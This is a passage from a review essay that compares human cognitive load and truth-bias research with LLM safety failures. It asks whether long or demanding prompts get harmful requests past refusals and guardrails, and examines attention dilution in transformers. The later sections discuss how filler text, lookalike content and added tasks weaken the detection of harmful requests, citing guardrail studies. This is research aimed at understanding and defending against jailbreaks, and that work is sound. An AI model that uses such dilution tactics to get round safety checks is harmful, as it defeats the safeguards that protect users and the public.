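Training also changes what people miss, even when the bags stay the same. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, taught some volunteers to recognise threats and others to recognise harmless objects. All of them then judged the same 168 bags, each containing six objects. On the bags with the fewest objects from the training, sensitivity (d′) was 1.34 for the people who had studied harmless objects and 0.81 for those who had studied threats. Studying harmless objects apparently helped more because the threats in the test were all new. Researchers who attribute a miss to a crowded bag therefore need to know what the screener learned beforehand.

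### Why people miss rare threats

People also miss more threats when threats are rare, even if the bags are no harder to search. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. Their volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People also raise fewer false alarms when threats are rare, so Muhl-Richardson and colleagues attribute the effect to a more conservative criterion, meaning that people need stronger evidence before they report a threat.

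A hypothetical screener with a d′ of 3 checks 10,000 bags, of which 100 contain a threat. With the criterion c at 0, the screener misses about 7 threats and stops about 660 harmless bags. With c at 1.5, the screener misses 50 threats but stops only about 13 harmless bags. Total errors fall from about 670 to about 63, although the screener is no better at recognising threats. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible, or who is tired of searching innocent people's luggage, will drift towards the higher criterion. This is bad for an airport, because a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search. A criterion of about 1 would be enough to produce a miss rate of 30%.

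The criterion may not explain everything. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues cite eye-movement evidence that, when targets are rare, people more often stop searching before they have looked at the target, and more often fail to identify a target they have looked at. Stopping early is partly a decision about how much checking is enough, but it also leaves people with less evidence to judge, so sensitivity could fall as well.

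Many airports respond by making threats seem less rare. Threat image projection adds stored pictures of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners then learn whether they caught them. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of these projected threats. But the screeners in the study judged that 34% of the pictures had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The 88% may therefore overstate how well screeners would find a real threat that someone had tried to hide.

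Rarity differs from load because it adds nothing to perceive or remember, but researchers can unintentionally change both at once. Zhuo and colleagues doubled the inbox from 15 emails to 30 and kept two phishing emails in each, which halved the share of phishing from 13% to 7%. Any increase in clicks could have come from the extra work or from the greater rarity. The experiments in which half of the emails were fraudulent avoid this problem, but Nasser and colleagues acknowledge that real inboxes contain a far smaller share of phishing. People who expect half of their emails to be phishing may respond to load differently from people who expect almost none.

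### Tiredness over a long watch

Screeners can also get worse with time, even if the bags and the share of threats stay the same. Norman Mackworth studied this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. The task showed them very little and gave them very little to remember, so vigilance can fail without a heavy perceptual or memory load. As with the factory inspectors in Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a fall in detection over a shift may come mainly from a change in the criterion.

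Long watches usually involve rare targets, so researchers can easily mistake tiredness for the low-prevalence effect. They can measure tiredness by comparing the beginning and end of a session, with the difficulty of the items and the share of threats held constant. To measure the effect of rarity, they should change the share of threats and compare the same stage of each session. A test of load should hold both the share of threats and the time on task constant. Mendes and colleagues gave their screeners ten-minute breaks in half-hour cycles to limit fatigue. In the train experiment, the heaviest load always came in the last part of the fifteen minutes, when the students had practised most and been working longest.

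## How load affects belief and the detection of lies

Email and baggage screeners look for signs of harm, while jurors and interviewers have to decide whether to believe what someone says. People making that decision tend to show truth bias, which means they judge statements true more often than the statements are true. One influential theory holds that people under cognitive load are especially prone to this bias because rejecting a statement takes more mental work than accepting it. If so, load could lead someone to believe a falsehood even when they have read and understood every word.

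### Two accounts of belief

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) draws on two rival accounts of belief from seventeenth-century philosophy. René Descartes thought that people can understand an idea before accepting or rejecting it. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that people can reject it only afterwards. Psychologists call these the Cartesian and Spinozan accounts.

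Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library. In a Cartesian library, the librarian puts a blue tag on every factual book and a red tag on every novel, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. In a Spinozan library, the librarian tags only novels. This saves work, but a new novel looks like a factual book until the librarian tags it.

The two librarians give the same answers if they have time to finish tagging, so only an interruption can show which system is in use. If someone asks about a novel that hasn't been checked, the Cartesian librarian doesn't know what it is, while the Spinozan librarian calls it factual. The Spinozan account therefore predicts that load will make people mistake falsehoods for truths, but not the reverse.

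### The experiments of 1990 and 1993

In the first experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, 35 students learned what they thought was Hopi vocabulary. A screen showed a sentence such as "A twyrin is a doctor", followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after this label, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they judged which sentences had been true. The interruption hardly changed how often they identified true sentences correctly (55% without it, 58% with it), but their accuracy on false sentences fell from 55% to 35%.

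In the second experiment, students watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. On the interrupted trials, they also had to identify a tone as high or low. The table shows how often they later remembered a smile as genuine.

| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine smiles | 60% | 65% |
| False smiles | 35% | 65% |

On some trials the students learned that a smile was false before they saw it, but this did not protect them from the effect. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people cannot easily choose to start from disbelief.

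The table also fits a simpler explanation, that students who were interrupted forgot the labels and guessed "genuine" about two times out of three. They called 65% of the smiles genuine, whether the smiles were genuine or false. If the task is treated as detecting false smiles, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.6 to 0 after an interruption, and the criterion (c) rose from about −0.1 to 0.4. The exact match between the two 65% rates may be partly luck, since each comes from 18 students judging two faces each.

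Accuracy on true items hardly changed, and Gilbert and colleagues argued that a general tendency to answer "true" would have raised it. But forgetting lowers accuracy on true items, so it could have cancelled out the increase from guessing "true".

The researchers gave two further arguments against the guessing explanation. When students in the vocabulary experiment saw new sentences, they mistook 8% for false sentences from the lesson and only 3% for true ones, so they did not seem inclined to guess "true". They also answered as quickly about interrupted sentences as about others, whereas people in doubt might have been slower. Neither argument rules out guessing. Familiar statements tend to seem truer, so people may guess differently about a sentence they recognise than about one they have never seen, and someone who has forgotten a label can still guess quickly.

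In a third experiment, without interruptions, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. They sometimes speed-read a false sentence about it shortly before judging whether that sentence was true. They judged 75.5% of these sentences correctly, compared with 83.1% of false sentences they had not just read. This fits the Spinozan account, but familiarity may also have made the sentences seem truer.

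*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested whether load also changes decisions. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) describes its main design. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. While the false statements were on screen, half the participants also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared.

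The busy readers recommended prison sentences that followed the false statements more closely than undistracted readers' did. Pantazi and colleagues calculate this effect as f = 0.68, where 0.25 counts as medium. The busy readers also misremembered more false statements as true, but their memory for true statements was no different. In another of the 1993 experiments, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read false information about.

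Researchers still use this account. For example, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* uses it to explain why people who look up medical advice in a hurry may accept claims they would otherwise reject.

### What happens when people can answer "unsure"

Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, proposed the informed Cartesian account, in which load leaves people undecided and truth bias appears when they then have to guess. "Truth" is usually the sensible guess because most people tell the truth most of the time. The sensible guess may be different in other settings. Police officers, for instance, tend to judge suspects' statements to be lies.

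They adapted the experiment with the smiles and ran it with 82 students. Each student watched twenty silent eight-second clips of people talking about someone they had supposedly met on holiday. After each clip, the word "Lie" or "Truth" appeared for three seconds. For eight of the clips, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the word appeared, and the student had to press the space bar. The students then saw a still picture of each speaker, except those in the first two and last two clips, and tried to remember which word had followed the clip.

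One group of 42 had to answer "lie" or "truth". They answered "truth" for 56% of the interrupted speakers and 47% of the others, which reproduces the effect Gilbert and colleagues found. Another group of 39 could also answer "unsure". Of their other answers, 51% were "truth" for interrupted speakers and 48% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Street and Kingstone calculated odds of almost 11 to 1 that load made no difference in this group.

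The students answered "unsure" only 10% of the time, but this could be enough to remove the bias. Out of 100 forced answers about interrupted speakers, 56 would be "truth". If ten of those 56 became "unsure", 46 of the remaining 90 answers would be "truth", or 51%. Street and Kingstone found that the extra option reduced "truth" answers but not "lie" answers. If the students had automatically believed every speaker and load had stopped them from correcting this, they should have answered "truth" as often as they did without the "unsure" option.

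A defender of Spinoza could reply that the students believed the speakers unconsciously and only reported doubt. Street and Kingstone point out that the evidence for the Spinozan account also consists of people's reported judgments, so this defence would undermine that evidence too. A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested whether students remembered a label, not whether they could spot a liar. The tone interrupted them after the clip, while they were reading whether the speaker had lied.

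The experiment suggests that part of the apparent credulity under load comes from the answers participants were allowed to give. This is a change in criterion, like the one in Conway and colleagues' experiment, where people under memory load were more willing to call any email genuine. A gatekeeper who can refer doubtful cases to someone else doesn't have to guess, and developers can give a language model a similar option.

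### Does load damage only the memory of falsehood?

The Spinozan account predicts that load should interfere with "false" labels but not with "true" ones. In *Believe it or not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) reproduced this effect only with statements that are uninformative when false. For example, learning that someone does not walk barefoot to work tells a reader little about them. The effect did not appear with statements such as "this person is liberal", because learning that this is false suggests that the person is conservative, which a reader can remember as a fact in its own right.

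A summary by the Psychonomic Society, *How do we decide what's true or false?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a later study in which load weakened memory for "true" labels. It suggests that people record whether something is true or false when that is useful. A quiz player benefits from remembering wrong answers, but someone learning a language gains little from remembering that a translation was wrong.

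Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested how people store these labels, using a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people invented product claims, most of which carried a badge saying "true" or "false". One group saw mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones. Neither group remembered one kind of label significantly better than the other. This counts against the idea that the mind tags only falsehoods, but the experiment didn't test people under load.

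Some evidence still suggests that load interferes more with rejecting claims than with accepting them. In an experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people read fact-checks of claims that were new to them. Confirming a true claim raised average belief in it from 4.0 to 5.5 without load and to 5.1 under load. Correcting a false claim reduced belief in it without load but had no effect under load. However, if understanding the false claim had made readers under load believe it, they should have believed it more than people who had never seen it, and they did not.

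### Truth bias without load

Pantazi and colleagues asked whether truth bias occurs even without cognitive load. In their first experiment, 74 French-speaking students listened to two crime reports in which one speaker read only true statements and the other only false ones. The students knew which speaker to disbelieve. Half also had to count every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have").

Both groups judged an offender more severely when the false statements made the crime sound worse. The effect was 0.48 standard deviations for the listeners who were counting and 0.57 for the others, so load did not increase it. Both groups also remembered false statements as true more often than true statements as false. The counting did burden the listeners, who remembered less overall, but it did not make them especially likely to mistake false statements for true ones.

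A second experiment, much closer to the original 1993 design, again found truth bias in both groups and no significant effect of load on their judgments. This is weaker evidence that load makes no difference. The analysis included only 43 people, and those given the extra task responded correctly on just 18% of its trials, so they may have largely ignored it.

How the statements were presented mattered more. When Pantazi and colleagues presented them one at a time in a list rather than in a story, the bias was much smaller. A list may make it easier to store each statement with its own label, or a false detail may seem more believable when it fits a coherent story. *Processing of veracity cues* also reports that people remembered false statements in stories as true more often than they remembered true ones as false, and that making the labels harder to tell apart did little to change this.

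### More time or more judgments?

If rejecting a statement takes a second, slower step, people should be less likely to believe it when they have longer to think. Earlier studies seemed to confirm this. Raters who judged a speaker several times during an interview believed the speaker less as it went on. *The Source of the Truth Bias* (Street and Masip, 2015) tested whether the extra time caused this decline.

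In their first experiment, 83 students watched twelve people answer three questions about a filmed theft. Half of the speakers lied in all three answers and half told the truth, and the students judged each speaker after every answer. The share of "truth" judgments fell from 61% after one answer to 56% after two and 54% after three. It also fell when the researchers played the answers in reverse order, so the drop was not simply due to speakers looking less honest in their later answers.

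How long students had watched a speaker did not predict their judgments. In another experiment, the bias also declined when students saw only the first eight seconds of each answer. Street and Masip concluded that judging repeatedly reduced the bias, perhaps because students began comparing the answers. In sound-only recordings, "truth" judgments fell by 10 percentage points for speakers whose answers seemed inconsistent and by 1 point for the rest.

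These experiments varied viewing time rather than mental load, so they do not rule out an effect of load. They suggest that extra time may help a screener little unless the screener uses it to check one part of a story against another.

Becoming less trusting did not make the students much better at spotting lies. Over all three answers, they judged 62% of truthful statements and 53% of deceptive ones to be true. This gives a d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, of only about 0.2. When people discriminate this poorly, a change in how often they catch lies will mostly reflect how ready they are to call anyone a liar.

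### Load on the judge and load on the liar

A larger body of research puts load on the person who may be lying, to try to make lies easier to detect. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) reviews the theory. Someone telling the truth can usually just remember what happened, while a liar may have to hold back the truth, invent something plausible, keep it consistent and watch whether the listener believes it. An unexpected question or an extra task should therefore be harder for the liar, who may hesitate, make speech errors or have wider pupils.

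The method is weaker against rehearsed lies. Walczyk and colleagues note that a rehearsed liar can recall a prepared answer with much less effort, and that most theories of lying deal with spontaneous lies.

"Cognitive load helps to detect lies" and "cognitive load makes people believe lies" can both be true, because the first is about load on the speaker and the second is about load on the listener. Load on the liar is meant to produce more clues, which would make the listener better at telling lies from truths. Load on the listener adds no clues and may leave the listener less able to use the existing ones. Only the research on listeners is relevant to overloaded prompts, because people can take their time writing them.

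### From believing a statement to granting a request

The people in these experiments judged whether statements were true or decided how to treat the person described, but none of them had to grant or refuse a request. A bank clerk may refuse to reveal an account number because the rules forbid it, or reveal it just to end the call, regardless of whether they believe the caller's story.

The crime-report experiments come closest to linking belief with action. In three experiments, Pantazi and colleagues measured how many false statements each person remembered as true and how far the false statements had swayed that person's judgments of the offenders. The two measures had correlations of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.42, so differences in memory accounted for 9% to 18% of the differences in judgment. The true link may be stronger, because short memory tests are imprecise, but information can also influence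 people who do not believe it. Pantazi and colleagues describe research in which people who were asked whether someone was aggressive, and answered no, later rated that person as more aggressive.

Truth bias matters most when permission depends on a claim. A busy receptionist may let in a stranger who says she has come to repair the lift, when he would have turned her away if he had doubted her. But if a customer asks for something to poison a neighbour and a busy pharmacist hands it over, the pharmacist has either missed what the customer said or failed to act on it. Too much trust does not explain this mistake, because believing the customer is the reason to refuse.

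## The argument from overloaded people to overloaded models, and what it predicts

The claim that language models fail as busy people do rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Load makes people miss harmful items that they would otherwise catch.
2. This happens because checking for harm and doing the main task share a limited capacity.
3. A language model has a matching capacity, which its main task and its safety check also share.
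4. Prompts that use more of this capacity therefore get past refusals more often.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that overload impairs the safety check before it impairs performance on the task. An overloaded model might instead keep refusing harmful requests but get worse at arithmetic, or answer a harmful request too badly to be useful. It might also refuse whenever it could not finish the safety check.

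### What the human evidence supports

The best evidence that load makes people miss harmful items comes from research on perceptual load and baggage screening. People become less sensitive to a faint shape when their main task is more visually demanding, and screeners miss more threats in cluttered bags. The email experiments give weaker support, because memory load reduced accuracy only slightly and may have changed people's criterion for flagging an email. Research on belief supports a different claim, that busy people accept statements they would otherwise doubt. People also miss more threats when threats are rare or the watch is long, but neither condition adds load, so these findings support none of the argument's premises.

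Much less of this evidence shows that a shared capacity is responsible. Navon and Miller, in *The Role of Outcome Conflict in Dual-Task Interference*, describe the usual inference that two tasks must draw on a common pool of resources because they suffer when done together. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-task interference in simple tasks*, sets out two alternatives, a bottleneck and cross talk. If a clerk adds up invoices while checking letters for threats, a bottleneck would mean that the clerk can't decide about a letter and a sum at the same moment, so one has to wait. Cross talk would mean that figures in the letters get mixed up with the sums. Pashler found strong evidence of a bottleneck in choosing actions, and argued that it challenges common ideas about attentional resources.

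Psychologists also disagree about why working memory is limited. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues compare three explanations: memories fade with time, they share a limited resource, or they interfere with one another. *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* argues that many effects usually taken as signs of a limited resource would be just as likely if there were no such resource.

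A screener can miss more threats in fuller bags even when examining every item equally well. *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors* explains this with signal detection theory, in which every extra item is another chance for something harmless to look like the target. Suppose each harmless item in a bag has a 2% chance of looking suspicious enough to trigger an alarm. A harmless bag of five items then causes a false alarm about 10% of the time, and a harmless bag of fifty about 64% of the time. To keep false alarms at 10% with fifty items, the screener has to demand more evidence from each item. If the average threat stands three standard deviations above the average harmless item, the share of dangerous bags that trigger an alarm falls from 84% to 59%. Sensitivity (d′) for the whole bag falls from 2.3 to 1.5, although the screener has not run out of capacity. A fall in d′ on longer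 prompts would therefore not by itself show that a model was overloaded.

### The "attention budget" as working memory

*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* defends the premise that models, like people, have a limited working memory, which it defines as an "attention budget" for holding, filtering and processing the information in the context window. It compares the knowledge stored in a model's parameters to human long-term memory.

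On this definition, as in cognitive load theory, load differs from length. A request to list 100 countries and their capitals needs a long answer but creates little load, because the model can recall each pair separately.

The term "attention budget" comes from Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, which gives two reasons why the budget is limited. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, relates every token to every other, so ten times as many tokens means a hundred times as many pairs. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones, so models have less experience with long ones. This second reason does not support the idea of a fixed capacity, because training on more long texts might make up for the lack of experience.

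To measure load, *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* uses attention entropy:

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention weight on token i, the share of the model's attention that goes to that token. Entropy is zero when one token gets all the attention and highest when every token gets an equal share. In Mistral-7B, a small open model, entropy rose from 4.44 on the easiest of four levels of arithmetic problems to 6.10 on the hardest. When the researchers added reasoning steps, entropy on the hardest problems fell to 5.92. Longer text normally raises entropy, so they took the fall as a sign that reasoning helps the model focus on fewer things at once.

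This is weak evidence of a limited capacity. Harder problems may contain more numbers that the model needs to read, and the experiment did not test whether high entropy led to wrong answers. The paper also says in one place that the researchers matched input length across difficulty levels, and in another that they matched it within each level. If they matched it only within levels, longer problems could explain the rise.

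The mapping also combines attention as a limited resource with attention as the selection of information, two meanings that Oberauer's *Working Memory and Attention* separates. A model might select the wrong information without running out of any limited resource.

*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* also cites studies in which models, like people, do worse when they have to compare a letter with one further back in a sequence. Three later studies question whether this shows a human-like capacity. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) attributes some of the errors to misunderstanding the task. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) objects that the letters stay in the prompt, so the model can look them up. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026)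 attributes the errors to interference between letters.

The paper calls the comparison a design analogy and does not claim that models and brains work the same way. Its experiments did not involve refusals. Even if a model has an attention budget, the experiments give no reason to think that its safety check and main task share it.

*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* proposes a more explicit capacity, W, with overload beginning when the relevant and irrelevant tokens together exceed it. Because this formula depends only on the total number of tokens, it cannot explain the paper's hypothesis that irrelevant filler does more harm than relevant filler of the same length.

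### Seven predictions that could fail

*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* acknowledges the criticism that load theory can explain any result after the fact. Supporters of the theory can answer by stating in advance which results would count against it. They also have to specify that the harmful request is a target the model should detect rather than a distractor, because memory load can make people more likely to notice distractors.

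1. **Detection falls as harmless material grows.** A researcher keeps the harmful request the same and adds harmless text. The prediction fails if the model refuses the request as often in a long prompt as in a short one.

2. **Filler that resembles the harmful request hurts more than neutral filler of equal length.** Letters similar to the target make a visual search harder, so a dangerous question about chemicals should be harder to detect among safe chemistry questions than among gardening tips. The prediction fails if both kinds of filler cause equally many misses, or if the gardening tips cause more. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found a comparable effect in a memory task, where similar items made models less accurate even when the length stayed the same.

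3. **An added task hurts at equal length.** Two prompts contain the same passage, but only one asks the model to translate it. The prediction fails if the model detects the harmful request equally well in both.

4. **Errors are misses, not false alarms.** A person who overlooks a threat usually lets it through. The prediction fails if the same wrapping also makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. This prediction assumes that the model answers when it detects nothing. If load only blurred the difference between harmful and harmless requests, both kinds of error could increase.

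5. **A reminder of the goal restores detection.** Reminders helped people judge emails, especially under a heavier memory load. A reminder should therefore help a model more with overloaded prompts than with simple ones. The prediction fails if it does not, or if the model refuses more harmful requests only because it refuses more of everything.

6. **An "unsure" option removes the lean toward acceptance.** People under load called fewer statements true when they could say they were unsure. A model could have the option of referring a request to a person. The prediction fails if the model still answers as many harmful requests, and its "unsure" responses only replace refusals. Such a failure would count against the idea that overloaded models guess, but a shared capacity could still exist.

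7. **Extra time helps.** A model can use extra time by writing out its reasoning before it answers. The prediction fails if this does not improve detection in overloaded prompts. The human evidence for this prediction is weak, since watching a speaker for longer did not in itself make people less trusting. Written reasoning also adds text for the model to process, so supporters of load theory have to explain why it should reduce load overall.

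### Two simpler predictors

An alternative explanation to load is that harmful text makes up a smaller share of a longer input. A 50-word harmful request is 20% of a 250-word prompt but less than 0.2% of a 32,000-word one. *LongGuard* found that guardrails caught 74% of unsafe prompts when harmful text made up at least half of the input, and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%.

*LongGuard* also filled inputs by repeating the harmful text, to separate the effect of that text's share of the input from the effect of length. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words, detection fell by 18 percentage points with repetition and by 51 with harmless filler. The falling share therefore seems to explain most of the decline with harmless filler, as the dilution account would predict, though length also matters.

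Adding filler to a request lengthens the prompt and lowers the share of harmful text, so comparing prompts of equal length that contain the same request rules out both length and the share of harmful text as explanations.

The other rival explanation is distance from the safety-training data. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes "mismatched generalization", in which a model can understand a type of input but has had little safety training on it. A model might refuse a plainly worded request because its safety training included many similar ones, yet answer the same request inside a long technical report. If the report was easy to follow, this could happen even under low load.

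*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that gaps in safety training are not the whole explanation. Across 20 open models, an attack that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if both models represented prompts in similar ways. But similar training could produce similar representations, so this finding does not rule out distance as an explanation.

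The table shows what each rival predicts in the seven tests.

| Prediction from load | Share of harmful text | Distance from safety training |
|---|---|---|
| More harmless text hurts | Agrees | Agrees if safety training used mostly short prompts |
| Similar filler hurts more at equal length | No difference | Depends on which filler is more like the training prompts |
| An added task hurts at equal length | No difference | Agrees if training rarely combined several tasks |
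| Errors are misses | Agrees | Could be either kind of error |
| A reminder helps | Almost no effect | Agrees if the reminder makes the prompt more like the training prompts |
| An "unsure" option removes the lean toward acceptance | No prediction | Depends on whether training included this option |
| Extra time helps | No improvement unless the reasoning repeats the request | Agrees if the reasoning restates the request plainly |

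Longer prompts are a poor test of load because they also dilute the harmful content. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. Load and dilution both predict this result. It would be more informative to keep the prompt length fixed and change the type of filler or add a task.

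Distance from safety training is harder to separate from load, because unusual prompts are often demanding too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), for example, adding harmless Wikipedia documents to the input made guardrails more likely to call both harmful and harmless requests safe. The guardrails may have learned to associate encyclopedic text with safety, or the extra complexity may have made them uncertain, so that they defaulted to "safe". Only the second explanation involves load. Replacing the documents with equally long but simpler encyclopedic text would help separate the two.

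A more general test would vary familiarity and difficulty separately, using some prompts with an unusual format but an easy task and others with a familiar format but several interdependent tasks. The demanding prompts should get past refusals more often if load matters most, and the unusual ones should if distance from the safety-training data does. The distance explanation can become as circular as the load explanation if researchers infer distance from the model's failure to refuse, and outsiders often cannot see the training data they would need to measure it directly.

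Further training could help test whether overload explains the missed refusals. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained a model to give the same refusal to 100 harmful requests and to disguised versions of them. Researchers could do the same with overloaded prompts and then test the model on new ones. If it refused those but did no better than before on other demanding tasks of the same length, a gap in safety training would be the better explanation. That result would not completely rule out load, because practice can also make a task less demanding for people.

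## Attention and capacity in a transformer

The comparison with busy people works only if a language model has a capacity that a demanding prompt can use up. The usual candidate is attention, the part of a transformer that selects information from the prompt. Attention in this sense is a short calculation, so we can work out what happens to one item as the prompt grows.

### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that passes information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, describe what one head does:

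1. It turns each token's list into three new ones, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information that would be useful at that token, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on.
2. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the others. Each comparison gives a score, which is higher for a better match.
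3. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight is positive and the weights sum to one.
4. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

Each attention head learns its own way of computing queries, keys and values, so different heads can pick out different information from the same prompt. In text-generating models, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Filler after a harmful sentence therefore cannot change the model's representation of that sentence. It can only compete with the sentence for attention weight when later tokens, including the last one before the answer, draw on the prompt.

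Suppose that a head gives one token, such as the key word in a harmful request, a score 5 points higher than every other token, and that the others all tie. In a prompt of n tokens, the weight of that token is:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

| Tokens in the prompt | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
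| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

The token matches the query equally well in every row. Its attention weight falls only because the weights must sum to one and each added token receives a small share. This is very close to what Benoni and Tsal mean by dilution.

The scores of the other tokens matter as well as their number. If 99 of the others in the 1,000-token prompt resembled the target and scored 3 points higher than the rest, the target's weight would fall from 0.13 to 0.05. Dilution in attention therefore predicts, as load theory does, that filler resembling a harmful request will hide it better than neutral filler of the same length. Finding this effect would rule out the share of harmful text as the whole explanation, but would not establish that the model was overloaded.

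### Why attention spreads out

Veličković and colleagues proved that every softmax head spreads its weight out in this way if the input is long enough. The proof assumes that the scores stay within fixed limits and that the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax, is above zero. At zero, all the weight would go to the highest score. At the usual temperature of 1, if the highest score exceeds the lowest by δ, no token's weight in an input of n tokens can be more than e^δ/n, which falls towards zero as n grows. Scores do stay within limits if the model has a finite vocabulary and its layers compute continuous functions (functions without sudden jumps).

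What counts as "long enough" depends on δ. The researchers gave two small Gemma models from Google a file of about 4,000 tokens of code and found that δ averaged 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other. With a δ of 5.7, no token in such a file could get more than about 7% of a head's weight. But δ reached 14.8 in one head of the smaller model, where a single token among a million could get more than 70% of the weight. The theorem covers that head too, but the head could stay focused in any prompt that people send today.

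To see the effect on accuracy, the researchers trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Larger models with many heads also miss single items. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted one faulty line in a body of code and showed it to Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 5 to 10,000 lines of the surrounding code. Accuracy fell sharply as the code grew, although the fault stayed the same. They attribute this to dilution, but longer code also contains more lines that could be mistaken for the fault.

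### Dilution or lookalikes?

An experiment on document search helps separate these two causes. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to name the document that answers a question, with the whole collection in its prompt. The model named the right document 95.8% of the time when the collection held 500 documents, and 0.2% of the time when it held 10,000 (about a million tokens).

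The right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The layer's total output shrank by only about 36%, so it still passed on plenty of information, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents. Some heads still picked out the right document after the model had stopped naming it. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, while the model named it for 18.8%.

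The researchers also tested a conventional search system, built from the same base model, which compares the question with each document separately. The documents therefore don't share a limited amount of attention, yet accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as the collection grew. Larger collections contained more documents that closely resembled the right one, and each could be mistaken for it. These similar documents could explain most of the language model's decline, and dilution of attention could explain the remaining drop from about 20% to 0.2%. Consistent with this explanation, two changes that keep attention more focused raised the language model's accuracy back to about 20%.

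Google's Gemini-3-flash, with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Gollapudi and colleagues cite this as evidence that the drop is not specific to their own model. But the conventional system scored close to 16.2%, so lookalikes alone might explain most of Gemini's drop too.

### Designs that keep attention focused

The simplest remedy is to multiply all the scores by a number that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. In the worked example, doubling the scores at 10,000 tokens would raise the lead from 5 to 10 and the weight from 0.015 to 0.69. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mathematically justifies this kind of scaling, which Qwen models already use. Too little scaling makes tokens almost indistinguishable, and too much stops them from exchanging information. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling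 of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) adds that the right amount depends on the gaps between scores as well as on length.

Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. A clearly irrelevant token then takes no weight from the others, so adding more such tokens doesn't reduce the weight on relevant ones. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained small models to look up stored items in sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on sequences about a thousand times longer. The softmax model was right 3.0% of the time, and the best model with exact zeros was right 95.3% of the time. However, none of the models could sort sequences eight times longer than those in training.

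*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a network that avoids blending many items by setting the temperature to zero. After training on sets of at most 16 items, the network found the top item in at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items. A version trained with ordinary soft counting was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096, but its accuracy rose above 99.9% when Mohsenvand switched the trained network to zero temperature. This version had learned the right comparisons, but soft counting kept them from showing in its answers. The zero-temperature method requires a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of items.

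Some widely used models don't read everything in full detail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an open model that uses a small, fast component to score all the earlier tokens, so that attention reads only the highest-scoring ones. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that its successor, V4, accepts a million tokens but selects only 512 or 1,024 compressed entries to read at a time. In the smaller version of V4, 21 layers select entries and 20 read a summary of the context compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

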